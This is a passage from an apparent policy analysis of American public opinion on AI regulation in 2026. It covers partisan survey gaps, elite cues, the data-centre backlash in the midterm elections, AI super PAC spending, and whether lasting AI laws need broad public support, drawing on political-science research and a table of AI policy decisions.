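Annenberg nevertheless publicised the spring results, with their 24-point gap, as a sign of low polarisation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* bases this reading partly on majorities of both parties giving the same answer and partly on a comparison with other issues. The survey asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than President Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said "better". This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight,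 and the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

A gap of 65 points is still very large, so the result supports only the claim that AI divides the parties less than other issues do. The question also measures loyalty to two politicians more than opinion about AI. A more informative result is that 22 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans expected Harris to have done about the same as Trump on AI, compared with 6 or 7 per cent on immigration. This suggests that a fair number of partisans did not yet think the parties differed on AI.

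The gap also varies widely by question. The table shows some of the differences Annenberg found, as percentages of each party's supporters.

| Answer | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Summer | 80 | 58 | 22 |
| AI will have a negative effect on the environment | Summer | 58 | 37 | 21 |
| AI will have a negative effect on jobs | Summer | 66 | 50 | 16 |
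| Opposed to new data centres in their area | Summer | 69 | 54 | 15 |
| AI will have a negative effect on the economy | Spring | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| AI will have a negative effect on privacy | Summer | 74 | 65 | 9 |
| AI will have a negative effect on the United States | Summer | 41 | 36 | 5 |
| AI will have a positive effect on medical research | Spring | 57 | 57 | 0 |

The parties are furthest apart on regulation and the environment, which they were arguing about long before AI. They barely differ on AI's effect on the country as a whole. This suggests that much of the present division comes from those older disputes, and that Democrats and Republicans do not hold very different views of the technology itself. If so, how a bill frames the problem could affect how far apart the parties are. A bill about privacy would start with a smaller partisan gap than one about the environmental harm from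 data centres.

In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, most Democrats and most Republicans also agreed that it was important to keep AI under human control and protect workers, according to the Los Angeles Times. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm.

### How the gap has changed

In Pew Research Center surveys in 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* reports that this gap had closed by June 2025, when 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, about three-quarters of Democrats, but only about half of Republicans, said AI was developing too fast.

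These figures don't form a single trend in which Republicans go from 15 points ahead to level to more than 20 behind, because Pew asked about a feeling and AP-NORC asked about speed. Someone can be more concerned than excited and still think the pace is about right, perhaps because they worry about China. Only Pew repeated the same question, and its figures show that the Republican lead in concern had vanished by mid-2025. They cannot show how large a Democratic lead has opened since.

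The best evidence for 2026 comes from Annenberg's two rounds of interviews, in spring and summer. Over those four months the parties moved together. The gap between Democrats and Republicans on regulation went from 24 to 22 points, a change within the margin of error. The gap on data centres went from 18 to 15 points, because opposition rose by 12 points among Democrats and by 15 among Republicans.

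The gap between Republicans' and Democrats' opinions of AI companies has widened. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of the most visible companies in the United States each year. Axios reported in May 2026 that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. Among Republicans, 44 per cent said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 35 per cent of Democrats.

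One explanation for these shifts is that people worry more about a technology when the other party is in power. Pew's first two surveys took place under a Democratic president and the later polls under a Republican one. In 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans but only 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, which fits this explanation. If this is the main cause, the gap should shrink or reverse under the next Democratic president. The other explanation is that Republicans have been following Trump, who has embraced the industry. In that case, the gap might outlast him.

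### How leaders' positions reach voters

An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or other prominent figure that followers use to form their own position. An issue can become partisan through such cues when most people worry about it but have not settled on a policy. A leader publicly takes a side, and news reports link that side to the party. Supporters who follow politics hear the message first and tend to accept it because they trust the source, while the other party's supporters grow suspicious of it. Candidates who depart from the party's position then risk losing a primary, so the leaders' messages become more uniform and reach less attentive voters too.

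John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that when leaders of both parties agree, the best-informed citizens in both parties move towards the shared position, and that when leaders disagree, the best-informed citizens move furthest apart. On this view, more public knowledge about AI would not by itself prevent a party split, and could deepen one.

Experiments show how strongly party labels can affect people's views on policy. In *Party over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen gave liberal and conservative students either a generous or a harsh welfare proposal. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous one and conservatives the harsh one. When Cohen told them which party backed the proposal, they supported their own party's position even if it contradicted their ideology. They said afterwards that they had judged the proposal on its content.

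Students judging an invented proposal may have had little reason to resist. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2019) tested the influence of a real politician on a national sample. Trump had at different times taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, so the researchers could truthfully tell some people that he had taken the liberal position and others the conservative one. Republicans, especially those who knew little about politics, moved toward whichever position they were told he had taken. Outside experiments, Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, interviewed the same Danes before and after two parties reversed their positions on welfare benefits, and found that the parties' supporters quickly followed.

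In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), John Bullock gave people a fairly detailed description of a health care policy as well as the parties' positions on it, and the policy's content affected their opinions at least as much as the parties' positions did. People rely on party cues most when they have little other information, which is common with AI bills but less so with a nearby data centre.

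None of these experiments concerned AI, so they show only what could happen to opinion about it. The evidence of what has happened is mixed. Republicans view OpenAI more warmly than Democrats do, as one would expect if they were following Trump, and Axios suggests that his embrace of AI may be reassuring some of them. But if Republicans were simply copying Trump, they would also have thought worse of Anthropic than Democrats did, because the company had infuriated his administration by refusing to let it use Anthropic's technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Instead, Anthropic's reputation differed by only 1 point between the parties.

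Data centres fit the theory less well. Trump has strongly supported building them, yet Republican opposition to having one nearby rose from 39 to 54 per cent between spring and summer 2026. Some leaders followed their voters. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had predicted that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development" but later announced a halt to permits for data centres, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. After the elections, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, backed a nationwide moratorium on them, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026).

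A party cannot give voters a clear cue on AI while its leaders contradict each other, and voters do not yet see either party as an authority on the subject. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten thought neither was. This leaves room for agreement across parties, but many people's opinions could change once they hear a consistent message from a party they trust.

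### The example of climate change

Climate change shows that an issue can become partisan within about a decade. In the late 1990s, almost equal shares of Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. *A Widening Gap* (Dunlap and McCright, 2008) reported that by 2008 the parties differed by more than 30 points. Both parties had access to the same scientific findings, which grew stronger over the decade.

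Republican leaders do not seem to be solely responsible for their voters' turn against climate policy. As late as 2008, the party's presidential candidate, John McCain, was campaigning for limits on greenhouse gas emissions. Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, analysed decades of news coverage and found that messages from Democratic politicians were more common than those from Republicans and came before the growth of Republican scepticism. They concluded that many Republican voters turned against climate policy because they associated it with Democrats.

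If they are right, AI could become a party issue just because Democrats became the main voice for regulation, even if no Republican leader told voters to stop worrying about AI. Several Democrats campaigned on AI in 2026. A politician who campaigns on AI safety may win votes but also make the other party's supporters less willing to accept the policy.

AI might become a party issue more slowly than climate change did. Policies to cut emissions threatened coal, oil and gas, industries concentrated in Republican states and closely tied to that party. AI companies have donors and allies in both parties, and some of these companies ask for stricter rules. Voters can also experience many of the harms people fear from AI directly, such as losing a job or living beside a noisy data centre, so they do not depend on politicians to tell them about these. Loss of control over AI systems is more like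 climate change, because few people can observe it for themselves and they have to decide whose account to believe.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from the Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the Democratic 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Some of the winners had made data centres central to their campaigns. Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium on building them in Texas, defeated Abbott even though he had changed his position.

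Nazzaro and Frazin report that in the NBC News exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor, a total of 56 per cent. About three-quarters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), gives the same total, but for AI and data centres together.

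Voters could name as many major factors as they liked, so the result does not show that AI decided more than half of all votes. Hiscott and Hendrycks point out that more voters named government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran than AI. Questions that make people choose give a very different result. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. Even 1 per cent could matter in a close race, since the margin moves by two points if that many voters switch from one candidate to the other, but it could not produce a national landslide.

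Voters may also choose a candidate first and find reasons afterwards. A lifelong Democrat who hears Democratic candidates attack data centres all autumn can sincerely tell an interviewer that the issue was a major factor in her vote, although she would have voted the same way without it. Many Republicans felt as strongly about the issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but that they voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

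The strongest case that AI helped the Democrats comes from a survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, written by the survey's researchers for Talking Points Memo, reports that 48 per cent of people who opposed local data centres intended to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25 per cent for the Republican. Much of that difference arises because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres. But opponents were still more likely to favour Democratic candidates after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics.

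This makes it less likely that party loyalty explains everything, but it does not show that data centres changed votes. Someone angry with Trump over prices might both turn against the data centres he promotes and vote Democratic. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish this from the researchers' explanation. Such anger was common in 2026. A CBS News (2026) analysis of the network's own exit polls treats the election as a referendum on Trump, in which people who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats.

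Local ballot measures show opinion more clearly, because no candidate's party appears beside the question. Opponents of development won 40 of the 41 votes on data centres. Voters approved 27 measures to restrict data centres or express opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Mills quotes Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, who saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions.

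That is good evidence of agreement across parties on a particular policy, but much weaker evidence of agreement about catastrophic risk, because a town can vote against a data centre for the same reasons it would vote against a warehouse or a quarry. When opponents of data centres gave their reasons in their own words in the August survey, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of electricity and other utilities. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry.

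### The AI industry's political spending

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy during the campaign. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules and has backing from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so neither has treated AI as one party's issue.

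Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed (85 per cent) won, according to NDTV Profit. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates (59 per cent) won. These win rates do not measure influence, because Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats where its candidates would have won anyway. A few days before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

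They fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York City in June. One of the candidates, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the most advanced AI models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost, and the result looked at first like a warning to any politician who wanted to regulate AI.

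The details do not support that reading well. Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Voters were therefore not choosing between a candidate for AI regulation and one against it. The side that spent nearly twice as much lost, which suggests that money did not decide the result either. The attack also caused problems for its funders. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested, and Ron Conway, a prominent donor to the network, said he would not give again.

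In the general election, Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that normally votes Republican by a wide margin. Democrats using industry support against Republicans is one way AI could become a party issue, even though the industry was trying to win allies in both parties.

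Some winners did not fit the division between the networks. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI regulation. Public First backed Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks.

Supporters of regulation will need such Republicans. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed to the 60-vote rule after the election and advised anyone serious about AI legislation to build a broad coalition. The rule benefits his network, which needs only 41 senators on its side to block a bill.

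## The argument that lasting policy needs broad public support

A coalition that can pass a law may be unable to protect it ten years later. One argument for consensus is that a government needs the public behind it to control a danger like AI for long:

1. Elected governments adopt costly rules only when the public wants them.
2. If a rule lacks broad support, a later government reverses it or people ignore it.
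3. Reducing AI risk takes rules that are costly and have to last.
4. Effective governance of AI risk therefore needs broad public support.

This argument is about agreement on policy, not on how dangerous AI is. Its first premise requires only a majority when the government adopts the rule, but its second requires enough support to outlast a change of government, which in a two-party system usually means support in both parties. Evidence for one premise may therefore not support the other.

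### How closely governments follow opinion

Political scientists measure the link between opinion and policy in two ways. Responsiveness is whether a policy becomes more likely as support for it rises, and congruence is whether the majority gets what it wants. Suppose a legislature passes 10 per cent of the bills that have 40 per cent support and 40 per cent of those that have 80 per cent support. It is responsive, because bills with more support pass more often, but the majority often doesn't get what it wants, because most of the bills with 80 per cent support still fail.

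In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Page and Shapiro (1983) compared 357 significant shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 with changes in policy. Policy did not change in a third of all cases. When it did, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. The match was closest when the shift in opinion was large and stable and people cared about the issue. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion affects policy more than the reverse.

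In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated support for 39 policies in each American state and compared it with state law. Higher support made a policy much more likely, but the law matched majority opinion only about half the time. It matched more often on salient issues. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* confirmed this gap with newer data on seven health and immigration policies, and found that states were more likely to change their policy to match majority opinion when the majority was large.

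Individual legislators match public opinion somewhat more often. Matsusaka (2025) studied laws that opponents later challenged in referendums and used the results to compare each legislator's vote with opinion in the district. The two matched 66 per cent of the time. Only contested laws face a referendum, so the figure may be higher for routine ones.

*Collective Representation in Congress* (Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki, 2025) is the most direct test of the first premise. It uses large annual surveys of public opinion on 103 important bills or decisions before Congress between 2006 and 2022, which were described to respondents without naming the party behind them. Congress did what most people wanted on 55 per cent of them. Among the 95 that needed approval from both chambers, Congress passed 35 of the 69 that a majority supported (51 per cent) and 8 of the 26 that a majority opposed (31 per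 cent).

The eight unpopular bills show that a bill can pass without majority support, even one as costly as the 2008 rescue of the financial system. But party leaders choose which bills to bring forward, and about seven in ten of the bills they chose had majority support. Many unpopular ideas never become serious proposals, so Congress may depend on public opinion more than the difference between 51 and 31 per cent suggests.

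Popularity is even further from being enough to get a policy enacted. In 2019–2021 the House passed bills to require background checks for gun buyers and to let the government negotiate drug prices. More than 90 per cent of Democratic voters and 80 per cent of Republican voters supported them, but neither passed the Senate. Independent safety standards for AI companies, which 86 per cent of Americans favour, could also fail to become law.

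Bills are even harder to pass when the parties disagree. After 2011, the popular bills that divided the parties and still passed the Senate all used budget reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the filibuster but applies only to taxes and spending. A law requiring AI developers to get a licence would probably not qualify. In the United States, the first premise is therefore more accurate if it refers to support from legislators in both parties rather than from most of the public.

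### Whose opinion counts

The first premise would also fail if governments ignored ordinary citizens. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page seemed to show this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 proposals that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each became policy within four years. They estimated how much the outcome depended on the opinions of people with middle incomes, those of people at the 90th percentile of income, and the positions of interest groups.

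Gilens and Page found that middle-income opinion predicted policy well on its own, with a coefficient of 0.64. When they added the preferences of the affluent and of interest groups to the model, that coefficient fell to 0.03, while the coefficients for the affluent and interest groups were 0.76 and 0.56. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence and get what they want mainly when richer people want it too.

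The influence of two groups is hard to separate when they usually agree. The correlation between middle-income and affluent opinion was 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir (2015) simulated data with the same overlap, in which middle-income opinion had a true coefficient of about 0.4. Gilens and Page's method still estimated it at essentially zero in more than 20 per cent of trials. Their full model also explained less than a tenth of the variation in policy outcomes.

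Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, used the same data to count how often each group won when the middle and the affluent disagreed. Majorities of the two groups took opposite sides on only 185 proposals, as Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy* reports. The middle got its way on 47 per cent of these and the affluent on 53 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

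In earlier work, Gilens tried to separate the groups by keeping only proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this selection created Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. The table illustrates the paradox with invented figures.

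| Proposals | Support among the poor | Share that become policy |
|---|---|---|
| The rich like them more than the poor do | 30% | 40% |
| The rich like them more than the poor do | 50% | 50% |
| The rich like them less than the poor do | 50% | 30% |
| The rich like them less than the poor do | 70% | 40% |

Within each kind of proposal, 20 points more support among the poor raises the chance of success by 10 points. But if the two kinds are equally common and a researcher combines them, the chance of success is 40 per cent at every level of support, and the poor seem to have no influence.

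Proposals that the rich like more still do better in this example, as they do in the real data. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised this with Enns in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026), and suggested that the usual view that the rich have more influence might still hold after the correction. Enns replied that this pattern is not the same as responsiveness, and that nobody yet has a good theory of it. In an earlier paper, *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, he pointed out that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent.

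So the claim that ordinary people's opinions have no influence is much weaker than it looked in 2014. But none of these studies can measure the influence of the very rich. Enns notes that a family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. The people who gave millions to the AI super PACs are far richer, and they could have a large influence even if the merely affluent do not.

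### Why support can fall after a law passes

If governments do respond to opinion, adopting a law may reduce the demand for it. Christopher Wlezien explained why in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). A thermostat turns the heat on when a room is colder than the chosen temperature and off when the room reaches it. Similarly, the public's demand for more of a policy is R = P* − P, where P* is the level people prefer and P is the current level. R is negative when people want less. Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about defence and social spending, and found that demand for further spending tended to fall after spending rose.

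Suppose the strictness of AI regulation runs from 0 to 100, and the public consists of five equal-sized groups that each prefer a different level. The current level is 20, and a new law raises it to 60.

| Preferred level (P*) | R before the law (P = 20) | R after the law (P = 60) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | −50 |
| 30 | +10 | −30 |
| 50 | +30 | −10 |
| 70 | +50 | +10 |
| 90 | +70 | +30 |

Before the law, 80 per cent of people want more regulation. Afterwards only 40 per cent do and 60 per cent want less, although nobody's preferred level has changed. A milder law that raised regulation only to level 40 would have left 60 per cent still wanting more.

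In summer 2026, 68 per cent of Americans said government had done "too little" to regulate AI. This shows the direction in which people want policy to move, but not how far. If Congress passed a law and the figure fell to 45 per cent, opponents might call it a backlash, but the law might have satisfied some of the people who had wanted it. To tell which had happened, pollsters would have to ask whether people want to keep the law.

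In the thermostatic model of public opinion, demand for regulation falls after the government regulates, but only if people notice what it has done. Few would notice a requirement that a dozen developers test their models in a new way. Demand could then stay high after a substantial law had passed, and politicians would get little credit for passing it.

### Permissive consensus and constraining dissensus

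Public inattention can also give leaders room to act. Leon Lindberg and Stuart Scheingold described this in *Europe's Would-Be Polity* (1970), a study of the early European Community. Most citizens vaguely favoured European integration but paid little attention to it, and governments and officials worked out the details among themselves. Lindberg and Scheingold called this a "permissive consensus". Under such a consensus, people accept the general direction without having approved any particular measure.

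Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks argued in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009) that European integration had come to face a "constraining dissensus". From the early 1990s, elections and referendums drew the wider public into debates about integration, and some parties turned it into a dispute about national identity. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, and French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed European constitution in 2005. Leaders now had to consider what voters at home would accept when they negotiated.

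Public disagreement slowed European integration but did not stop it. Governments put much of the failed constitution into the Lisbon Treaty, which nearly all of them ratified without a referendum. But in 2016, more than 40 years after Britain joined the European Community, British voters chose to leave the European Union. A permissive consensus can be enough to build institutions, but it does not guarantee that they will last once people start to care about them.

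American opinion on AI combines the two conditions. The 91 per cent who want guardrails, few of whom rank AI among the country's main problems, resemble Lindberg and Scheingold's Europeans. They leave officials considerable freedom over technical matters such as how to evaluate a model. But on data centres, many people have firm opinions about particular projects and vote on them. Rules for developers could become contested in the same way if they imposed costs that people noticed, or if one party made them part of its identity.

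### Why some laws last

Australia's carbon price fits the second premise well. Before the 2010 election the prime minister, Julia Gillard, promised there would be no carbon tax. The election left her Labor Party without a majority, and she agreed to a carbon price with the Greens and independents. It passed the House of Representatives in 2011 by 74 votes to 72. From July 2012 large polluters paid A$23 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, campaigned to "axe the tax" and won the 2013 election. Parliament repealed the carbon price in July 2014.

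The US Affordable Care Act, which extended health insurance to millions of people, began in much the same way. No Republican voted for the final bill in 2010, and for years more Americans disliked the law than liked it. By 2014, according to Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki, 55 per cent of the public wanted Congress to repeal it. Congress passed a repeal in its next session, but President Obama vetoed it. In 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, but repeal failed in the Senate by 51 votes to 49.

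The results differed partly because of institutions and partly because of what people stood to lose. The veto gave the American law time, whereas Abbott had a majority in the lower house at once and needed to win over only a few senators. Abbott also kept most of the tax cuts and higher benefits that Gillard had introduced to compensate households, so they could expect lower energy bills from repeal and would lose little. According to official forecasts in 2017, repealing the American law would have left more than 20 million additional people without insurance. Hospitals, patients' groups and some Republican governors fought to keep it.

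In *Stable Condition* (2023), Daniel Hopkins found that public opinion of the Affordable Care Act hardly moved when its main benefits began. Support grew mostly after the 2016 election, when repeal became a real possibility, so seeing the law work does not fully explain why people came to like it. For most of its first seven years, the law lacked broad public agreement and survived because particular groups and institutions defended it.

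Broad support at the start does not guarantee that a policy will last either. In 1988 large majorities of both parties in Congress voted to protect older Americans against very high medical bills. Wealthier pensioners objected to the extra tax that paid for this, and Congress repealed most of the law the following year. Prohibition had even wider formal backing, since 46 of the 48 states ratified the constitutional amendment that banned alcohol. Millions of people drank anyway, because the ban tried to change the habits of a whole population, and the country reversed it in 1933.

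Statistical evidence also supports a weaker form of the second premise. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. A programme was more likely to end when the parties' strength in Congress had changed since its creation. A shift of seats between the parties removes fewer of a law's defenders when both parties support it than when only one does.

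For *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik looked for another source of durability by following several American reforms for years after Congress passed them. He found that reforms last when they change who has power and how people earn a living. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also arranged to abolish the agency that had set fares and routes. Airlines then built new networks and new companies entered the market, so a return to the old system would have hurt firms that had invested in the new one. The 1986 tax reform also had support from both parties and removed many special tax breaks. But Congress could still grant new ones, lobbyists kept asking for them, and much of the reform was gradually undone.

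For AI, this suggests giving people and firms a stake in the rules. A law that required independent audits would create a profession of auditors with a reason to defend it. Developers that had paid for secure facilities might want the law to make their competitors do the same. But such interests can also protect a bad rule. Auditors would gain from frequent audits whether or not they made anyone safer, and large developers might welcome requirements that small ones could not afford.

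### When support follows the policy

All these cases concern support before a law or opposition after it. But people can also come to support an unpopular policy after a government adopts it. In such cases, requiring agreement first would block a policy that people would later want to keep.

Stockholm's congestion charge is the best-known example. In January 2006 the city began a seven-month trial, charging drivers 10 to 20 kronor, depending on the time of day, each time they crossed the inner-city boundary. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Maria Börjesson, Jonas Eliasson and colleagues tracked public opinion in *The Stockholm Congestion Charges – 5 Years On* (2012). About 36 per cent of residents supported the charge in autumn 2005, just before the trial, and slightly more than half did by the following spring. In a referendum that September, after the trial had ended,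 53 per cent voted to keep the charge. Support had reached about 70 per cent by 2011.

The referendum result depended partly on who voted. Several surrounding municipalities, whose residents also paid the charge, held their own votes, and most rejected it. Still, a city that had waited for majority support would not have introduced the charge in 2006. Edinburgh held a vote in February 2005 on whether to introduce a similar scheme, and about three-quarters voted against it, so residents never got to try it.

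Stockholm's drivers saw shorter queues within days, but citizens could not judge the prevention of an AI catastrophe in this way. If a rule prevents a catastrophe, people see an ordinary year, which is what they would most likely have seen without the rule. Suppose a law halves the chance of a catastrophe from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent. The probability of ten safe years would rise from about 90 per cent to 95 per cent. Someone who at first thought it equally likely that the law worked and that it did nothing should, after ten safe years, be only 51 per cent confident that it worked.

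Voters do not seem to reward prevention even when its benefits are easier to estimate. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage.

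Incidents short of a catastrophe could make the danger visible, but they may not change many minds. About the same share of voters feared losing control of AI before and after the hacking by AI agents in 2026.

Support may also grow for reasons other than visible benefits. Gothenburg introduced a congestion charge in 2013, and support also rose afterwards, although the city had less congestion to relieve. In *Why Experience Changes Attitudes to Congestion Pricing* (2016), Börjesson, Eliasson and Carl Hamilton tested several explanations and attributed the rise mainly to status quo bias, people's tendency to prefer an arrangement because it already exists. The rise was limited, since 57 per cent of Gothenburg's voters still opposed the charge in a non-binding referendum in 2014.

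An AI rule could benefit from the same tendency. If people expected safety tests to ruin the industry, and useful new products kept appearing after the tests began, they might stop objecting without knowing whether the tests had prevented anything. This is less likely for a rule whose drawbacks stay visible, such as a long pause that delayed medicines people were waiting for. A government could also copy Stockholm and give an AI law a trial period. The trial could measure what the law cost, how many dangerous faults auditors found and how many of them developers fixed, but not how many catastrophes the law had prevented.

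### Which AI rules need broad support

The third premise does not distinguish between AI rules, which differ in what they cost and who pays. Incident reports and audits impose most of their costs on a small number of developers, and the public may hardly notice them. Under James Q. Wilson's typology in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), when a few companies bear the costs of a rule and the benefits are spread over everyone, the companies have a strong reason to organise against it, while each citizen has only a weak reason to defend it. The main threat to such a rule is then lobbying rather than public opposition. Silent agreement among 80 per cent of the public would do little to counter that lobbying, and a smaller number of people who voted on the issue might do more.

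A long pause in training larger models, or a tight limit on computing power, would affect far more people. It could reduce investment and jobs, delay services and raise fears of falling behind China. It would also have to last through several elections, since the risk would return when the policy ended. The argument for broad support is persuasive in this case. An opposition leader could promise to restore growth, much as Abbott promised to lower energy bills, and the government could not point to the disaster it had prevented. The government should not count on support rising later, as it did in Stockholm, where the rise allowed the charge to survive. It would therefore need the main opposition party to accept the policy from the beginning.

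Even then, the opposition party would only have to decide that repeal was not worth campaigning for. That decision depends on what the rule costs and who would fight to keep it, as well as on how many people approve of it. The party would not have to be enthusiastic about the rule, and its voters would not have to agree on how likely a catastrophe is.

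## What the record of AI laws shows

Between 2023 and 2026, governments in the United States and Europe made enough decisions about AI to test whether public agreement is necessary or sufficient for policy. The table lists eight decisions and their status in early December 2026. Federal pre-emption means national law overrides state law, and frontier developers are the companies that train the most advanced models.

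| Decision | Public opinion at the time | Officials and organised interests | Outcome | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order on AI, October 2023 | Most people who knew of ChatGPT feared too little regulation | Republican leaders promised to repeal it | Biden signed it without a vote in Congress | No: Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | 58% of Americans wanted strict regulation | Large AI companies wanted national rules; most Republican governors opposed the ban | The Senate removed it, 99–1 | Yes: Congress has passed no such ban since |
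| Later attempts at pre-emption, 2025–26 | About two-thirds said government had done too little | The White House in favour; state officials of both parties against a broad version | An executive order, but no statute | Undecided |
| Colorado's AI Act, 2024 | National majorities for regulation | Business groups against; the governor had reservations | Enacted | No: the state replaced it before it took effect |
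| Colorado's replacement, May 2026 | About two-thirds of Americans said government had done too little | Unanimous working group | Enacted, with fewer duties | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, 2025–26 | Majorities in favour in most polls | AI companies divided | Enacted, in California after an earlier veto | So far, but Congress may override them |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 84% of Europeans wanted careful management of AI at work | All 27 governments endorsed the text | Enacted | In part: the EU postponed the high-risk duties |
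| White House accord, September 2026 | 80% of Democratic and 61% of Republican voters wanted stricter regulation | The president and six companies agreed | Signed, but voluntary | Too early to tell |

In every case, most people favoured some form of regulation, yet the outcomes range from binding laws to an order that lasted less than 15 months. Public opinion therefore cannot explain why the outcomes differ. The cases did differ in how far officials and organised interests agreed, and in how many of them could block a decision.

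### What a president can do alone

Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and told federal agencies to write standards and guidance. In a Pew Research Center survey in summer 2023, before the order, 67 per cent of Americans who had heard of ChatGPT worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating it than that it would go too far.

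Biden's executive order was thus in line with public opinion, but the next president could revoke it without Congress. Republicans promised to do so in their 2024 platform, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. In a later executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called Biden's policy an attempt to "paralyze" the industry.

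The public still supported regulation. In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found that 58 per cent of Americans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly, including 66 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Agreement between Democratic and Republican voters did not protect the order, because their parties' leaders disagreed about it.

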